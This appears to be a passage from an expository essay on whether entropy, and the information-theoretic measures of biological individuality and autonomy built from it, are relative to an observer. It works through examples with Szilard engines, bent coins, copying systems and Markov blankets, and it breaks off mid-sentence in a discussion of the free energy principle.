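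For Shalizi's observer, who remembers where a gas started, entropy did not rise when the gas expanded freely. In Myrvold's terms, this memory is accurate but useless to someone with only pistons and heat baths, because the gas now responds to them exactly as if it had filled the box for years. He therefore defines coarse-grained entropy as the highest Gibbs entropy of any distribution that would respond in the same way to every manipulation in M. For an agent with only these tools, this entropy rises by one bit per molecule, as the measured entropy does. Wallace similarly concludes that information lowers a system's entropy only if it concerns features that the agent's operations can exploit.

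None of this explains why gases spread out. Myrvold assumes that heat baths have reached equilibrium and leaves the study of how they do so to another branch of physics. Albert's question about milk therefore still needs an answer like Boltzmann's. *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) objects that Myrvold makes thermodynamics look less fundamental by removing the tendency towards equilibrium from its laws. Myrvold also leaves open what the probabilities mean, though he says his results hold under any interpretation.

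### Relative, but to what?

Robertson and Prunkl think we should treat entropy the way physicists treat time, as relative but not a matter of opinion. Two travellers moving at different speeds can measure different times between the same two events, but everyone can agree on how much time passed in a given traveller's frame of reference. Similarly, everyone can agree on an entropy once they know which operations it is relative to.

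Robertson and Prunkl disagree with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that something is objective to the extent that it stays the same from one perspective to another. A flower looks different to a bumblebee than to a person, so by this test its appearance is not objective. Times and distances are likewise less objective than the spacetime interval, which combines them and is the same in every frame. Robertson and Prunkl reply that giving the time and distance in a named frame conveys the same facts as giving the interval. They would call times and distances less fundamental than the interval, but no less objective.

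Saying what a quantity is relative to isn't enough, though. Everyone could also agree that the entropy is 0.47 bits relative to the beliefs of the operator with the broken detector. But someone who used that number to predict the work would expect a gain of 0.37kT per cycle, when the engine actually loses 0.51kT. Entropy relative to means is different because the state of the system and the list of operations determine how much work is available, whatever anyone believes. The comparison with relativity therefore applies to dependence on means, but not to dependence on belief.

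In *Energy and information*, Lairez (2025) gives information a larger role, arguing that whether a process is irreversible depends on what we know. If someone removes a partition and puts it back without knowing what was in the box, nothing has happened as far as they can tell. If they knew that all the gas had been on the left, they would have to compress it to restore the original state. But in his example, the observer who knows where the gas was also has a gas detector. In both cases, pulling out the partition wastes the work the gas could have done on a piston.

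Some of thermodynamics passes even Nozick's test. The rule that entropy never decreases depends on what an agent can do, as the whifnium and whafnium pistons showed. But Wallace argues that no agent, however skilled, can keep turning heat from a single bath into work indefinitely, or keep moving heat from a cold bath to a hot one without supplying energy. He remarks that a demon that could do either would be able to power the electrical grid with heat from the air. Even an agent that could reverse the velocity of every molecule in a gas couldn't build an engine that, on average, turned more than 25% of the heat from a bath at 400 kelvin into work while discarding the rest at 300 kelvin.

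### Translating between agents

In relativity, the Lorentz transformation converts the time and distance between two events in one frame into their exact values in another. It works equally well in both directions. For thermodynamics, Robertson and Prunkl point to the rule in Faist and Renner's *Fundamental work cost of quantum processes* (2017).

Faist and Renner's framework is a resource theory, which specifies the operations agents can perform freely and treats anything that would let them do more as a resource. Faist and Renner allow any operation that leaves a system in thermal equilibrium unchanged. If agents could freely perform any other operation, they could extract unlimited work.

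In their example, Alice can observe the individual molecules of a gas, while Bob can observe only quantities such as its temperature, pressure and volume. Discarding the details turns Alice's description into Bob's. A "recovery map" leads from Bob's description back to Alice's by giving the best guess about the details from what Bob knows. (Robertson and Prunkl mistakenly describe it as leading from Alice's description to Bob's.) Suppose Alice has recorded that the molecule in a Szilard box is on the left, and Bob knows only that the box contains one molecule. Translating her description into his and back again gives even odds of left and right, so the bit that could have been used to extract kT ln 2 of work is lost.

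Faist and Renner state this limit explicitly. Alice and Bob agree about which processes are possible as long as Alice knows no more than the recovery map can supply. If she knows more and uses it, Bob may see a gas shrink into half its volume, in apparent violation of the second law. So the translation fails when Alice's extra abilities make a difference.

Sometimes neither agent's description is a coarser version of the other's. Suppose one chemist has only a whifnium piston and another has only a whafnium piston. Each can get 1.7 kilojoules from the same box of argon, but by different operations, and neither can work out what the other could do by discarding details from their own description. Comparing them requires a description that includes both kinds of argon and both pistons. Physics applied to that finer description is therefore the counterpart of the Lorentz transformation. Anyone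 with the description and a list of what each agent can do could calculate both entropies, but one agent's entropy alone isn't enough to calculate the other's.

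## How individuality and autonomy are defined from entropy

The gases in the last few sections were in boxes, which marked where each gas ended and its surroundings began. Living things are harder to separate from their surroundings and from each other. A human body contains about as many microbes as human cells, most worker ants never reproduce, and a virus can't copy itself without the machinery of the cell it infects. Biologists who define an individual by its skin, its DNA or its ability to reproduce have trouble counting the individuals in such cases.

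*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future, so that its present state helps to predict its next one. Under this definition, individuality comes in degrees, can occur at any level from molecules to cultures, and can be nested, as cells are in animals. Ideally, visitors to another planet could use the definition to find living things there without knowing what to look for.

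### Two ways to divide a prediction

Let S be the present state of the system that might be an individual, E the present state of its environment, and S' the system's next state. Time moves in steps, and the number of possible states is finite. The model needs a table of the probability of each next system state, given S and E, and a similar table for the environment. Krakauer and colleagues treat these transition probabilities as the mechanisms of the interaction. The model also needs a starting distribution, the probability of each combination of S and E at the first step. The tables and the starting distribution determine the probabilities of S, E and S' at any later step.

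The mutual information I(S,E;S') measures how well the present states of the system and its environment together predict the system's next state. One can split this total in either of two orders:

I(S,E;S') = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S)

I(S,E;S') = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E).

The first split credits the system with everything that its own state predicts, and credits the environment only with what it adds. The second gives the environment the first claim. Three of the four terms become measures:

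A* = I(S';S), A = I(S';S|E), nC = I(S';E|S).

A* stands for organismal individuality, A for colonial individuality and nC for environmentally determined individuality. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?* (2020), Krakauer gives mammals and birds as examples of organismal individuality. An ant colony or a spiderweb might be colonial, since its surroundings partly hold it together. A tornado is environmentally determined because it falls apart when the temperature and moisture change.

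The names given to these formulas have changed. An earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) used the same formulas but interpreted them differently. In that version, a high nC meant that the researcher had probably picked the wrong unit, while organisms were supposed to have a high A and colonies a high A* − A. The 2020 version assigns A* to organisms and A to colonies, and treats nC as measuring a form of individuality in its own right.

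Maxwell Ramstead, who works on a rival theory, told Quanta Magazine that a definition that fits hurricanes as well as organisms leaves out how a living thing maintains its own boundary. Krakauer and colleagues partly agree. They think telling biological individuals from other physical patterns also requires some mechanism of self-preservation, such as the control of body temperature, and their formulas don't include one.

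### A system that copies its environment

Let E be a fair bit that never changes, and let S copy E at every step. S starts as a fair bit independent of E. On the first step, S' equals E whatever S was, so S does not help predict S'. A* and A are both 0, and nC is 1 bit.

From then on S already equals E. It predicts S' perfectly, and

A* = H(S') − H(S'|S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Anyone who knows E has nothing left to learn about S', so

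A = H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E) = 0 − 0 = 0.

nC also drops to 0, because E adds nothing to what S predicts.

S always follows the same rule and has no memory of its own. Yet after one step its A* is the highest possible for a two-state system. Its nC is zero, so it also counts as "informationally closed". Krakauer and colleagues point out that such closure doesn't require causal independence, only that the system's state already predicts the environment's influence. Whether S is an individual therefore depends on whether the one bit that S and E share is attributed to the system, as in A*, or to the environment, as in A.

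If the roles are swapped, S is a fair bit that never changes and E copies it. After the first step, S, E and S' are again three copies of one fair bit, so the measures have the same values as before. This time the system actually keeps its own state, so the A of zero looks wrong instead. No formula that uses only the joint probabilities of S, E and S' can distinguish the two cases, because those probabilities are identical. Flipping S by hand would distinguish them, because S would return to its old value in the first case and stay flipped in the second.

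The table adds a system that ignores its environment and one whose next state depends on both.

| What the system does | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own bit, unrelated to E | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies a constant E, first step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies a constant E, later steps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays constant while E copies it, later steps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its bit if E is 0 and flips it if E is 1, with E random at each step | 0 | 1 | 1 |

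### When to condition on the environment

Three of the paper's five authors had faced this problem before, in work with the mathematician Jürgen Jost. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) wanted to measure how far a system determines its own behavior, and they chose between the formulas according to whether the system controls its environment or the reverse.

If the environment drives the system and the system can't influence it, they condition on the environment's history. Otherwise, patterns that the environment imposes would count as autonomy. An outdoor thermometer's reading predicts its reading a minute later, but only because the air temperature changes slowly. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, write the measure out as

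Aₘ = I(S';S|E₀,E₁,…,Eₘ),

where E₀ is the environment's present state and Eₘ its state m steps ago. A is the version with m = 0, which looks only at the present.

If the system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues use A*, which doesn't condition on the environment. In that case the environment's state records what the system did, so conditioning on it would subtract the system's own influence. This is why A was zero for the constant S with a copying environment.

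Most organisms both affect and respond to their surroundings, and Bertschinger and colleagues say that the ambiguity remains in such cases. Someone who knows the structure of the interaction can resolve it with a causal version of the measure. But even the causal version doesn't help with a system like the one in the last row of the table. Its next state depends entirely on S and E together, so one can't attribute it to either alone.

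In 2008, the right formula depended on whether the system was in control. The 2020 paper keeps both formulas and uses them to detect different forms of individuality. This has some merit, since a biologist may not know in advance what controls what. But it also allows someone to report a high A* without checking that the system controls anything, and the copying example shows how that can mislead.

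### Shared, unique and complementary information

Krakauer and colleagues try to make the division of credit more exact with a technique called partial information decomposition. It splits what S and E predict about S' into four parts: information that either of them provides (shared), information that only S provides, information that only E provides, and information that only the two together provide (complementary). Then

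A* = shared + unique to the system

A = complementary + unique to the system

nC = complementary + unique to the environment.

A* − A therefore equals the shared information minus the complementary information. Krakauer and colleagues compare this difference to nature versus nurture. When it is large, the system already contains much of the information it needs about its environment. When it is small or negative, the system has to keep interacting with the environment to get that information.

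Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the four parts of the decomposition, but A*, A and nC can be calculated without it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement and offer the decomposition only as an aid to intuition.

The dispute doesn't affect the copying example. A and nC are both zero there, so the whole bit is shared under any decomposition without negative parts, but that doesn't show whether the system or the environment produced it.

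### Two units with adjustable coupling

The 2020 paper illustrates the measures with a system and an environment that can each be in state +1 or −1. Leaving out a constant bias, the probability that the system's next state is +1 is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2(αs + βe + γse))),

where s and e are the present states. The number α sets how strongly the system repeats its own state, and β how strongly it follows the environment. The last term, γ, makes the effect of one state depend on the other. When γ acts alone, the system tends to keep its state if the environment is at +1 and to reverse it if the environment is at −1.

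When the environment takes a random state at every step and γ is zero, a system with α = 2 and β = 0 repeats its state 98% of the time. A* and A are then both 0.87 bits, and nC is zero. With α = 0 and β = 2, the system follows the environment instead, so A* and A are zero and nC is 0.87 bits.

The environment can also be given a memory, so that it repeats its own state 98% of the time, while the system that follows it stays the same. Once the process has settled down, A* is 0.70, A is still zero and nC has fallen to 0.17. Krakauer and colleagues describe such cases as adaptation, in which the system has internalised the flow of information from its environment. That seems generous, because A* rose as a result of the environment becoming more predictable. The system still has no memory and follows the same rule as before, so this is the copying example again with some noise.

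The organismal and colonial measures diverge when the system and environment interact more strongly. In the earlier example of a random environment and a system with α = 2, raising γ from 0 to 2 cuts A* from 0.87 to 0.19 and A from 0.87 to 0.50, while nC rises from zero to 0.31. The system now keeps its state reliably when the environment is at +1, but at −1 the two influences cancel and both next states are equally likely. If γ is 2 and α is zero, A* is zero, and A and nC are both 0.87. In general, Krakauer and colleagues find that organismal individuality persists under strong interaction only where α is also large. Under strong interaction, colonial individuality is easiest to see where α and β are small, and nC becomes almost indistinguishable from it.

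*Community First Theory* (Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi, 2026) applies A* − A to living cells. The researchers filmed the single-celled swimmer *Tetrahymena* in chambers 0.8 millimetres wide and tracked 105 cells over four generations. They treated one cell's kinetic energy as the system and the average kinetic energy of the other cells in the chamber as the environment. Early in life, 97% of cells shared information with their neighbours and had an A* − A clearly above zero, but only 38% did in the middle of the cell cycle.

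Ikegami and colleagues interpret a positive value of A* − A in two ways. They call it the mark of a self-sustaining individual, but they also classify the cells that have it as "coupled" to the community and say that cells with a value near zero have become coherent individuals. Both readings fit the formula because A* − A is large when a cell's past and its neighbours predict the same thing, and the formula gives no basis for attributing the prediction to one rather than the other.

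### Drawing the boundary

All these calculations take for granted which variables belong to the system. One might hope to find the boundary by trying every candidate and keeping the one with the highest score, but this fails for A* and A. Suppose we move some variables, D, from the environment into the system. The new value of A* is

I(S',D';S,D) = I(S';S) + I(D';S|S') + I(S',D';D|S).

The first term on the right is the old A*, and the other two can't be negative. The same holds for A, so neither measure falls when the system gets bigger.

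For example, suppose a cell carries one bit forward, and we count a memory chip in another building as part of the cell. If the chip stores a random bit, A* and A both rise from 1 to 2. With enough such additions, the best individual is the whole world. nC can rise or fall as the boundary moves, but it doesn't rule out this answer, because a system that includes everything has no environment and therefore an nC of zero.

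Krakauer and colleagues say that A* and A can't locate a precise boundary unless one adds a penalty for size, and that finding the best boundary isn't their aim. The more ambitious 2014 version proposed enlarging the system until its ability to predict itself stopped improving, a test the memory chip would pass. It argued that adding a second animal's limbs would probably not help to predict the first animal. That is true, but the enlarged system's A* also includes how well the limbs predict themselves.

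In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) used a simple penalty, dividing A* by the number of species in a group. They simulated an ecosystem in which species help or harm one another, reproduce and mutate. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species did. When mutation was almost too fast for any stable population to survive, single species scored highest. When all the species affected one another equally, there was no such effect in groups larger than pairs, which suggests that the larger groups depended on which species interacted with which.

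Dividing by size deals with the memory chip, whose average stays at 1 bit. But this penalty for size doesn't come from the definition of individuality. If Rajpal and colleagues had divided by the square root of the group's size instead, larger groups would have scored higher.

Even with an agreed penalty, the search can be enormous. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment. That is 4,094 for 12 variables and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Researchers also have to choose the variables first. *Tetrahymena* cells might have looked more or less individual if the researchers had recorded their shape instead of their speed.

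The time scale matters just as much. Suppose the bit that S copies does change, at random about once an hour. A* is nearly 1 bit if we compare states a second apart, and nearly zero if we compare them a day apart. Krakauer and colleagues call the choice of time scale critical, but they expect that researchers will rarely know the right variables or time scale beforehand and will have to find support for them by seeing which choices reveal individuals. This risks being circular, because the score meant to justify the variables depends on them.

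*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) adds that the candidates in this approach are fixed sets of variables, compared from one step to the next. An organism that moves, grows or divides doesn't stay within a fixed set, at least if the variables describe places.

### A missing account of probability

Krakauer and colleagues trace their measures through Shannon to Boltzmann and Clausius. They call individuality a natural extension of the ideas of Boltzmann and von Neumann, with foundations in statistical mechanics. The measures share Boltzmann's idea of coarse-graining, since a biologist groups detailed measurements into states of a system and an environment. But they use Shannon's formula, so unlike Boltzmann's entropy, they are undefined without a probability distribution.

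Much of the paper treats individuals as existing whether or not anyone notices them. Some, it says, may be visible to natural selection but "hard to detect by observers without suitable measurement principles". It also considers whether ant colonies and viruses count as individuals only because of a bias in human perception, and asks how we could tell if they were "real in a deeper physical sense". Quanta Magazine likewise describes Krakauer as looking for an objective way to identify the units of biology.

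This language is hard to reconcile with the epistemic reading, because an individual that nobody has detected can't depend on an observer's probabilities for its existence. It would fit a frequentist reading better, and Krakauer and colleagues begin with measurements of a random process. But they also describe entropy as uncertainty, and they don't say whose probabilities the starting distribution contains or, if the probabilities are frequencies, which population they would count.

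Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, points out that A*, A and related measures depend on the sampled probabilities and on the tasks in which one observes an agent, and concludes that they aren't intrinsic properties of the agent. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, object that the values of such measures depend on how a process started and how long it has run. They simulated rows of ten cells, each of which switches on or off according to a fixed rule, for 200 steps from every possible starting pattern. Under some rules, the amount of information a cell's state carried about its next state varied considerably with the starting pattern, even though the rule stayed the same.

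Researchers who calculate individuality or autonomy from entropy have had to choose for themselves where the probabilities come from, and they have chosen differently. Ingel and colleagues use the long-run fraction of time an artificial agent and its environment spend in each state. Rajpal and colleagues compare 10,000 simulated ecosystems at the same generation, because the populations in any one ecosystem keep changing. Ikegami and colleagues use the recording of each cell.

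These are all frequencies, but they can differ. In the copying example, a recording of one run contains only zeros or only ones after the first step. Nothing varies, so A* is zero. If we restart the process many times with a fresh random E and compare the runs at the same step, A* is 1 bit.

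## When two observers disagree about the same individual

In the copying example, a recording of one run gave an A* of zero, while a comparison of many runs gave 1 bit. One person could get both values, so the difference between them isn't a disagreement between observers. In the next three examples, Ruth and Tom watch the same system and use the same variables and time step. The only difference is that Ruth knows something about the system that Tom doesn't.

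### A coin, a key and a dial

A drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone takes a coin from the drawer and tosses it repeatedly. S is the latest toss and S' is the next one.

Ruth knows which kind of coin it is. One toss doesn't affect the next, and seeing it teaches her nothing new about the coin, so her A* is 0. Tom knows only what was in the drawer. Before he sees a toss, he thinks heads and tails equally likely. If the coin lands heads, he suspects that it is the kind that favours heads, and his probability that the next toss will match this one is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. His A* is therefore

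1 − h(0.82) ≈ 0.32 bits,

where h(p) is the entropy of a variable with two outcomes, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p.

Tom's A* changes if he keeps a record. After one toss, the A* he calculates for the next two falls to 0.09. After two heads it is 0.004, but after a head and then a tail it is back at 0.32. With a long enough record, he would learn the bias and his A* would fall to zero, like Ruth's, even though the coin had not changed.

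Learning can also raise the score. A device stores a fair bit, S. At each step it draws a fresh random bit, the key, and flips S if the key is 1. The new value, S', is the exclusive-or of S and the key. Tom never sees the keys, so whatever S is, he thinks S' is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and his A* is 0. Ruth sees each key as the device draws it, so she can work out S' from S. Without S she would have to guess, so her A* is 1 bit. If the keys count as the environment, this is the system in the last row of the earlier table, and Ruth's A* is the system's A. Krakauer and colleagues give exclusive-or as the standard case in which A is larger than A*.

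If Ruth looks at S once, she can calculate every later state from what she sees and the keys. Her A* is then zero too, rather than 1 bit.

In the last example, a pointer moves round a dial with eight positions, one position per step. Tom doesn't know where it is, so he gives each position a probability of 1/8, for an entropy of 3 bits. Knowing the present position would remove all his uncertainty about the next one, so his A* is 3 bits. If someone tells him the pointer is in the top half of the dial, his A* drops to 2 bits. Ruth knows the position, so she has no uncertainty to remove, and her A* is 0.

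A* can't exceed H(S), the observer's uncertainty about the system's present state, so an observer who knows that state gets A* = 0 even if the next state is random. Similarly, A can't exceed H(S|E), and nC can't exceed H(E|S). An observer who knew the complete present state of the world would therefore give every cell, ant colony and tornado a score of zero on all three measures.

Observers can also disagree about which of two things is more of an individual. Someone who knows neither the coin's bias nor the keys scores the coin at 0.32 and the stored bit at 0, while someone who knows both scores the coin at 0 and the bit at 1.

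### Why the score can go either way

Let K be what Ruth knows and Tom doesn't. We can split the joint prediction of S' from S and K in either order, as we did with the system and its environment, and equating the two results gives

I(S';S|K) = I(S';S) + I(S';K|S) − I(S';K).

The left side is Ruth's A*, averaged over what she might have learned. It equals Tom's A*, plus the predictive information K adds for someone who already knows S, minus the predictive information K gives by itself. The coin's bias gives 0.53 bits about the next toss to someone who has seen no tosses, but only 0.21 bits to someone who has just seen one, so Ruth's average A* is 0.32 + 0.21 − 0.53 = 0. A key gives no information by itself and 1 bit to someone who knows S, so her average is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. For the dial, it is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0.

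This formula makes the disagreement look milder. Tom doesn't know the bias, but he can work out that anyone who knew it would get zero. Ruth can work out that someone who knew only about the drawer would get 0.32. Neither has made a mistake, because Ruth has calculated I(S';S|K) and Tom has calculated I(S';S), which are different quantities. Once we write an observer's knowledge into the formula as a variable, the result depends on which description we use rather than on what the observer believes.

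### What a frequentist reports

A frequentist ignores what Ruth and Tom know and counts outcomes. If the coin is the kind that favours heads, then in a million tosses about 81% of successive pairs are two heads, 1% are two tails, and 9% fall in each mixed order. These are the products of the separate frequencies, so A* is 0. If we instead take a million coins from the drawer and toss each one twice, about 41% of the pairs are two heads, 41% are two tails, and 9% fall in each mixed order, so A* is 0.32.

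Both counts are correct. They differ because a coin never changes its bias, so however long we toss one coin, it never behaves like the other kind. The process therefore isn't ergodic, and the frequentist has to choose between two populations, which is the reference-class problem again. The two answers are the same as Ruth's and Tom's, so in this example the frequentist reading doesn't remove the disagreement. It does turn a difference between people into a difference between populations, which is easier to state.

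The stored bit causes less trouble. All four combinations of S and S' occur equally often, in one device over time or in many devices at once, so A* is 0. A frequentist who has also recorded the keys can sort the steps by key (0 or 1) and will find 1 bit in each group.

One dial followed over time spends an eighth of its time at each position, which gives 3 bits. Many dials that started at random positions also give 3 bits. But if someone sets them all to the same position at noon and compares them at the same step, they match, so A* is 0. Whether Ruth knows where the pointer is doesn't affect any of these values.

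| A* in bits | Tom | Ruth | One system over time | Many systems at the same step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent coin | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Bit with keys | 0 | 1 | 0 (1 if sorted by key) | 0 (1 if sorted by key) |
| Dial | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 from random starts, 0 from the same start |

### The argument that individuality is relative

One can argue from examples like these that individuality, as these formulas measure it, exists only relative to an observer. The argument has three premises: the measure depends on a probability distribution, the distribution expresses an observer's information, and whatever depends on an observer's information is relative to that observer. The conclusion follows if all three are true.

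**The measure depends on a distribution.** *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) notes that A*, A and nC require joint probabilities for the system and its environment at successive times. But if we treat the bias and the keys as part of the environment, Ruth and Tom have the same transition probabilities in all three examples. They disagree only about which states the system and environment are in now. In the model used by Krakauer and colleagues, that is a disagreement about the starting distribution, not about the mechanisms.

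A different definition of individuality might not need a distribution. Doubrovinski replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. On this account, a thing persists if a short program can turn its present contents into its next contents and another short program can do the reverse. We can apply this test to a single history. For example, "move the pointer on by one" is a short program whether or not anyone knows where the pointer is.

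The method has two drawbacks. Program lengths depend on the programming language, by an amount that doesn't matter for large objects but would be much larger than the dial's 3 bits. The test of persistence is also too easy for simple patterns. If the whole starting pattern has a short description, short programs connect almost any region to any other, including patches of empty space. Doubrovinski therefore adds tests that disturb a region in many ways and look for the effects. The paper proves that these match, to within a constant, ordinary Shannon quantities calculated with every disturbance equally likely. The tests therefore still involve a probability distribution, but it doesn't describe what anyone knows.

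On the epistemic reading, the distribution represents an observer's information. A follower of Jaynes would add that it represents nothing else about the observer, since the same information must give the same entropy. Individuality would then be relative to a body of information, regardless of whether Tom or somebody else had it.

The frequentist reading makes this premise false, but it requires choosing a population. The physical reading needs a distribution that comes from the system's own laws. Boltzmann's defenders can appeal to the volume of phase space, because the motion of a gas preserves it. The nearest equivalent for a table of transition probabilities is a stationary distribution, which stays the same from one step to the next. The dial has only one, with 1/8 for each position, and it gives 3 bits. The stored bit with its random keys also has only one, and it gives 0 bits. These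 values don't depend on Ruth or Tom.

The coin has infinitely many stationary distributions, because any mixture of the two kinds of coin remains the same mixture however often we toss them. A drawer with only one kind gives an A* of 0, and an even mixture gives 0.32. The laws of coin-tossing don't determine which distribution to use. This makes the physical reading hard to apply to organisms, which also have features that vary between individuals but hardly change within one, such as their genes. A further problem is that a growing colony isn't in a stationary state.

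In one sense, whatever depends on information is obviously relative to the observer, but it also matters whether the information is true. Suppose Tom has to record two tosses of each of a great many coins, using as few bits as possible. With the best code for someone in his position, he needs 1.68 bits per coin, compared with 2 if he treated the tosses as unrelated. The 0.32 bits he saves are his A*. Ruth, who knows each coin's bias, needs only 0.94 bits per coin, but she saves nothing by using one toss to predict the other. Anyone can check these figures, including people who know more or less than Tom and Ruth do.

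Suppose somebody has misled Tom and all the coins are fair. He still calculates 0.32 and expects to use 1.68 bits per coin, but his code actually uses 2.38, which is more than he would need to write the tosses down one by one. He is in the same position as the operator of Szilard's engine whose detector had broken. The 0.32 now describes only what Tom believes, and he would be wrong to report it as a property of the coins.

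### Does relative mean arbitrary?

An observer's knowledge determines the value of A*, regardless of anyone's preferences. A* is therefore relative without being subjective, like the entropies that depend on an agent's means. The choice of observer could still be arbitrary.

In thermodynamics there is a good reason to choose one list of operations over another, because the operations an agent can perform determine how much work that agent can get. Someone who wants to predict a system has an equally good reason to use their own information. But a biologist who asks whether an ant colony is an individual usually isn't asking about their own ignorance. It would be strange if the colony stopped being an individual because somebody had learned its exact state.

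The biologist could adopt a convention about whose ignorance to use, as physicists do with the "standard observer" of a gas. A natural choice is someone who knows how the system works and how often it is in each state, but hasn't looked at it yet. That observer gets 3 bits for the dial and 0 for the stored bit. This choice fits the purpose of A*, which is supposed to measure how much looking at the present would help to predict the future. It works less well for the coin, where "how often" can mean how often this coin lands heads or how often coins from the drawer do.

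### Agency and reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a broader kind of relativity. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to obtain rewards by trial and error. They start from a definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary making it an individual, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

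They illustrate that the boundary is a choice with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could count a learning program's random-number generator as inside or outside the agent. They cite earlier work by Jiang showing that even an agent's best behavior can depend on where one draws the boundary.

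Goals are just as hard to infer from behavior. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees acts as if its goal were to keep the room at 20 degrees, and a rock acts as if its goal were to convince everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, any behavior is consistent with a reward that is always zero. Researchers who infer goals from behavior therefore need an additional principle to rule out such explanations, and maximum entropy is a standard choice.

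Abel and colleagues mostly describe dependence on description. Ruth and Tom would agree if they told each other everything they knew, but two people could know all the same facts about Bohr's stick and still put the boundary in different places. So Abel and colleagues' claim doesn't rely on the epistemic reading of entropy, and it would still hold if everyone adopted the frequentist one.

The weakest part of their case is their repeated description of these choices as "arbitrary". Their examples show that there is often more than one plausible frame, but not that all frames are equally good. They go on to ask which principles should guide the choice, and suggest one based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict or explain it. If that principle works, the choice isn't arbitrary. They also leave a precise definition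 of a frame for later work, so there is no rule yet for translating a verdict from one frame into another.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object in a footnote that this view makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system, so that agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. But depending on a frame doesn't by itself stop something from being objective, since times in relativity depend on a frame and are still objective. The objection is much stronger against arbitrary frames, because if any frame is as good as any other, calling something an agent shows little more than the speaker's choice of frame.

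Kagan and colleagues propose instead to classify systems by how they process information. Class I systems respond to their input without memory. Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs affect the response, but they follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules themselves change as a result of what the system has done, and only these systems can be agents. The classification is meant to rest on a system's intrinsic dynamics.

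This probably still requires choosing a description. For example, a neural network adjusts its connections as it learns. If we count the connections as part of the rule, the rule changes, and the network belongs in Class III. If we count them as part of the network's internal state, the learning procedure is a fixed rule for updating that state, and the network belongs in Class II. There is a similar ambiguity in Kagan and colleagues' examples, which put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers generally use the two names for the same kind of device.

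### Are Markov blankets in the world or in the model?

Abel and colleagues mention Markov blankets as one way to specify an agent's boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside, so that someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in the 1980s to simplify calculations on networks of variables, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later made it central to his free energy principle. This principle holds that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising free energy, which here means an upper limit on how surprising its states are for that kind of thing.

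Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is part of a scientist's model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary, like a cell membrane. They accuse Friston and others of treating a feature of the model as a feature of the world.

They use the knee-jerk reflex to show how much the two can differ. A doctor's hammer can make the spinal neurons fire, and so can a command from the patient's brain. In a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of the brain's command therefore includes the hammer, because both directly cause the neurons to fire.

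The statistics are correct. Suppose that a hammer blow and a command each happen half the time, independently, and that the neurons fire if either does. For someone who knows only that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 2/3. Learning that the hammer struck lowers it to 1/2. The hammer and the command become related once we take the firing into account, just as two coins did once a friend reported whether they matched. So the hammer has to be in the blanket, but nobody would call it part of the patient's boundary.

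The blanket also changes with the network's level of detail. The hammer affects the neurons by striking a tendon. If we add the tendon to the network, it replaces the hammer in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that "conditional independence is itself model-relative", and that researchers can't simply detect a blanket and use it to find where an organism ends.

Bruineberg and colleagues make the same complaint about a well-known simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles in a "primordial soup" push each other about and also influence each other electrochemically. Friston recorded which particles influenced which electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the inside of a system, and worked out their blanket, which formed a membrane-like layer around them. Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for leaving the mechanical forces out of this record.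 They also point out that someone has to specify what is inside before the method can find a blanket.

Their argument is about how blankets depend on description, but blankets can also depend on belief, as the bent coin shows. For Ruth, who knows the bias, the tosses are independent, so a toss needs no blanket. For Tom, every toss is evidence about the bias and therefore about every other toss, so the blanket of one toss is all the others. If they both add the bias to the network as a variable, they agree that it is the blanket of each toss.

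Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the critics have committed a fallacy of their own. They describe the free energy principle as a map of things that themselves act like maps, because the inside of such a system tracks what is outside, as a thermometer tracks the temperature. A scientist can map such a system without confusing the map with the system, or believing that the system literally draws inferences.

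They then connect the principle to Jaynes. Let q be the probabilities that the inside of a system encodes for the states outside, and let p be the scientist's joint probabilities for those outside states together with the present state of the blanket and the inside. The free energy is

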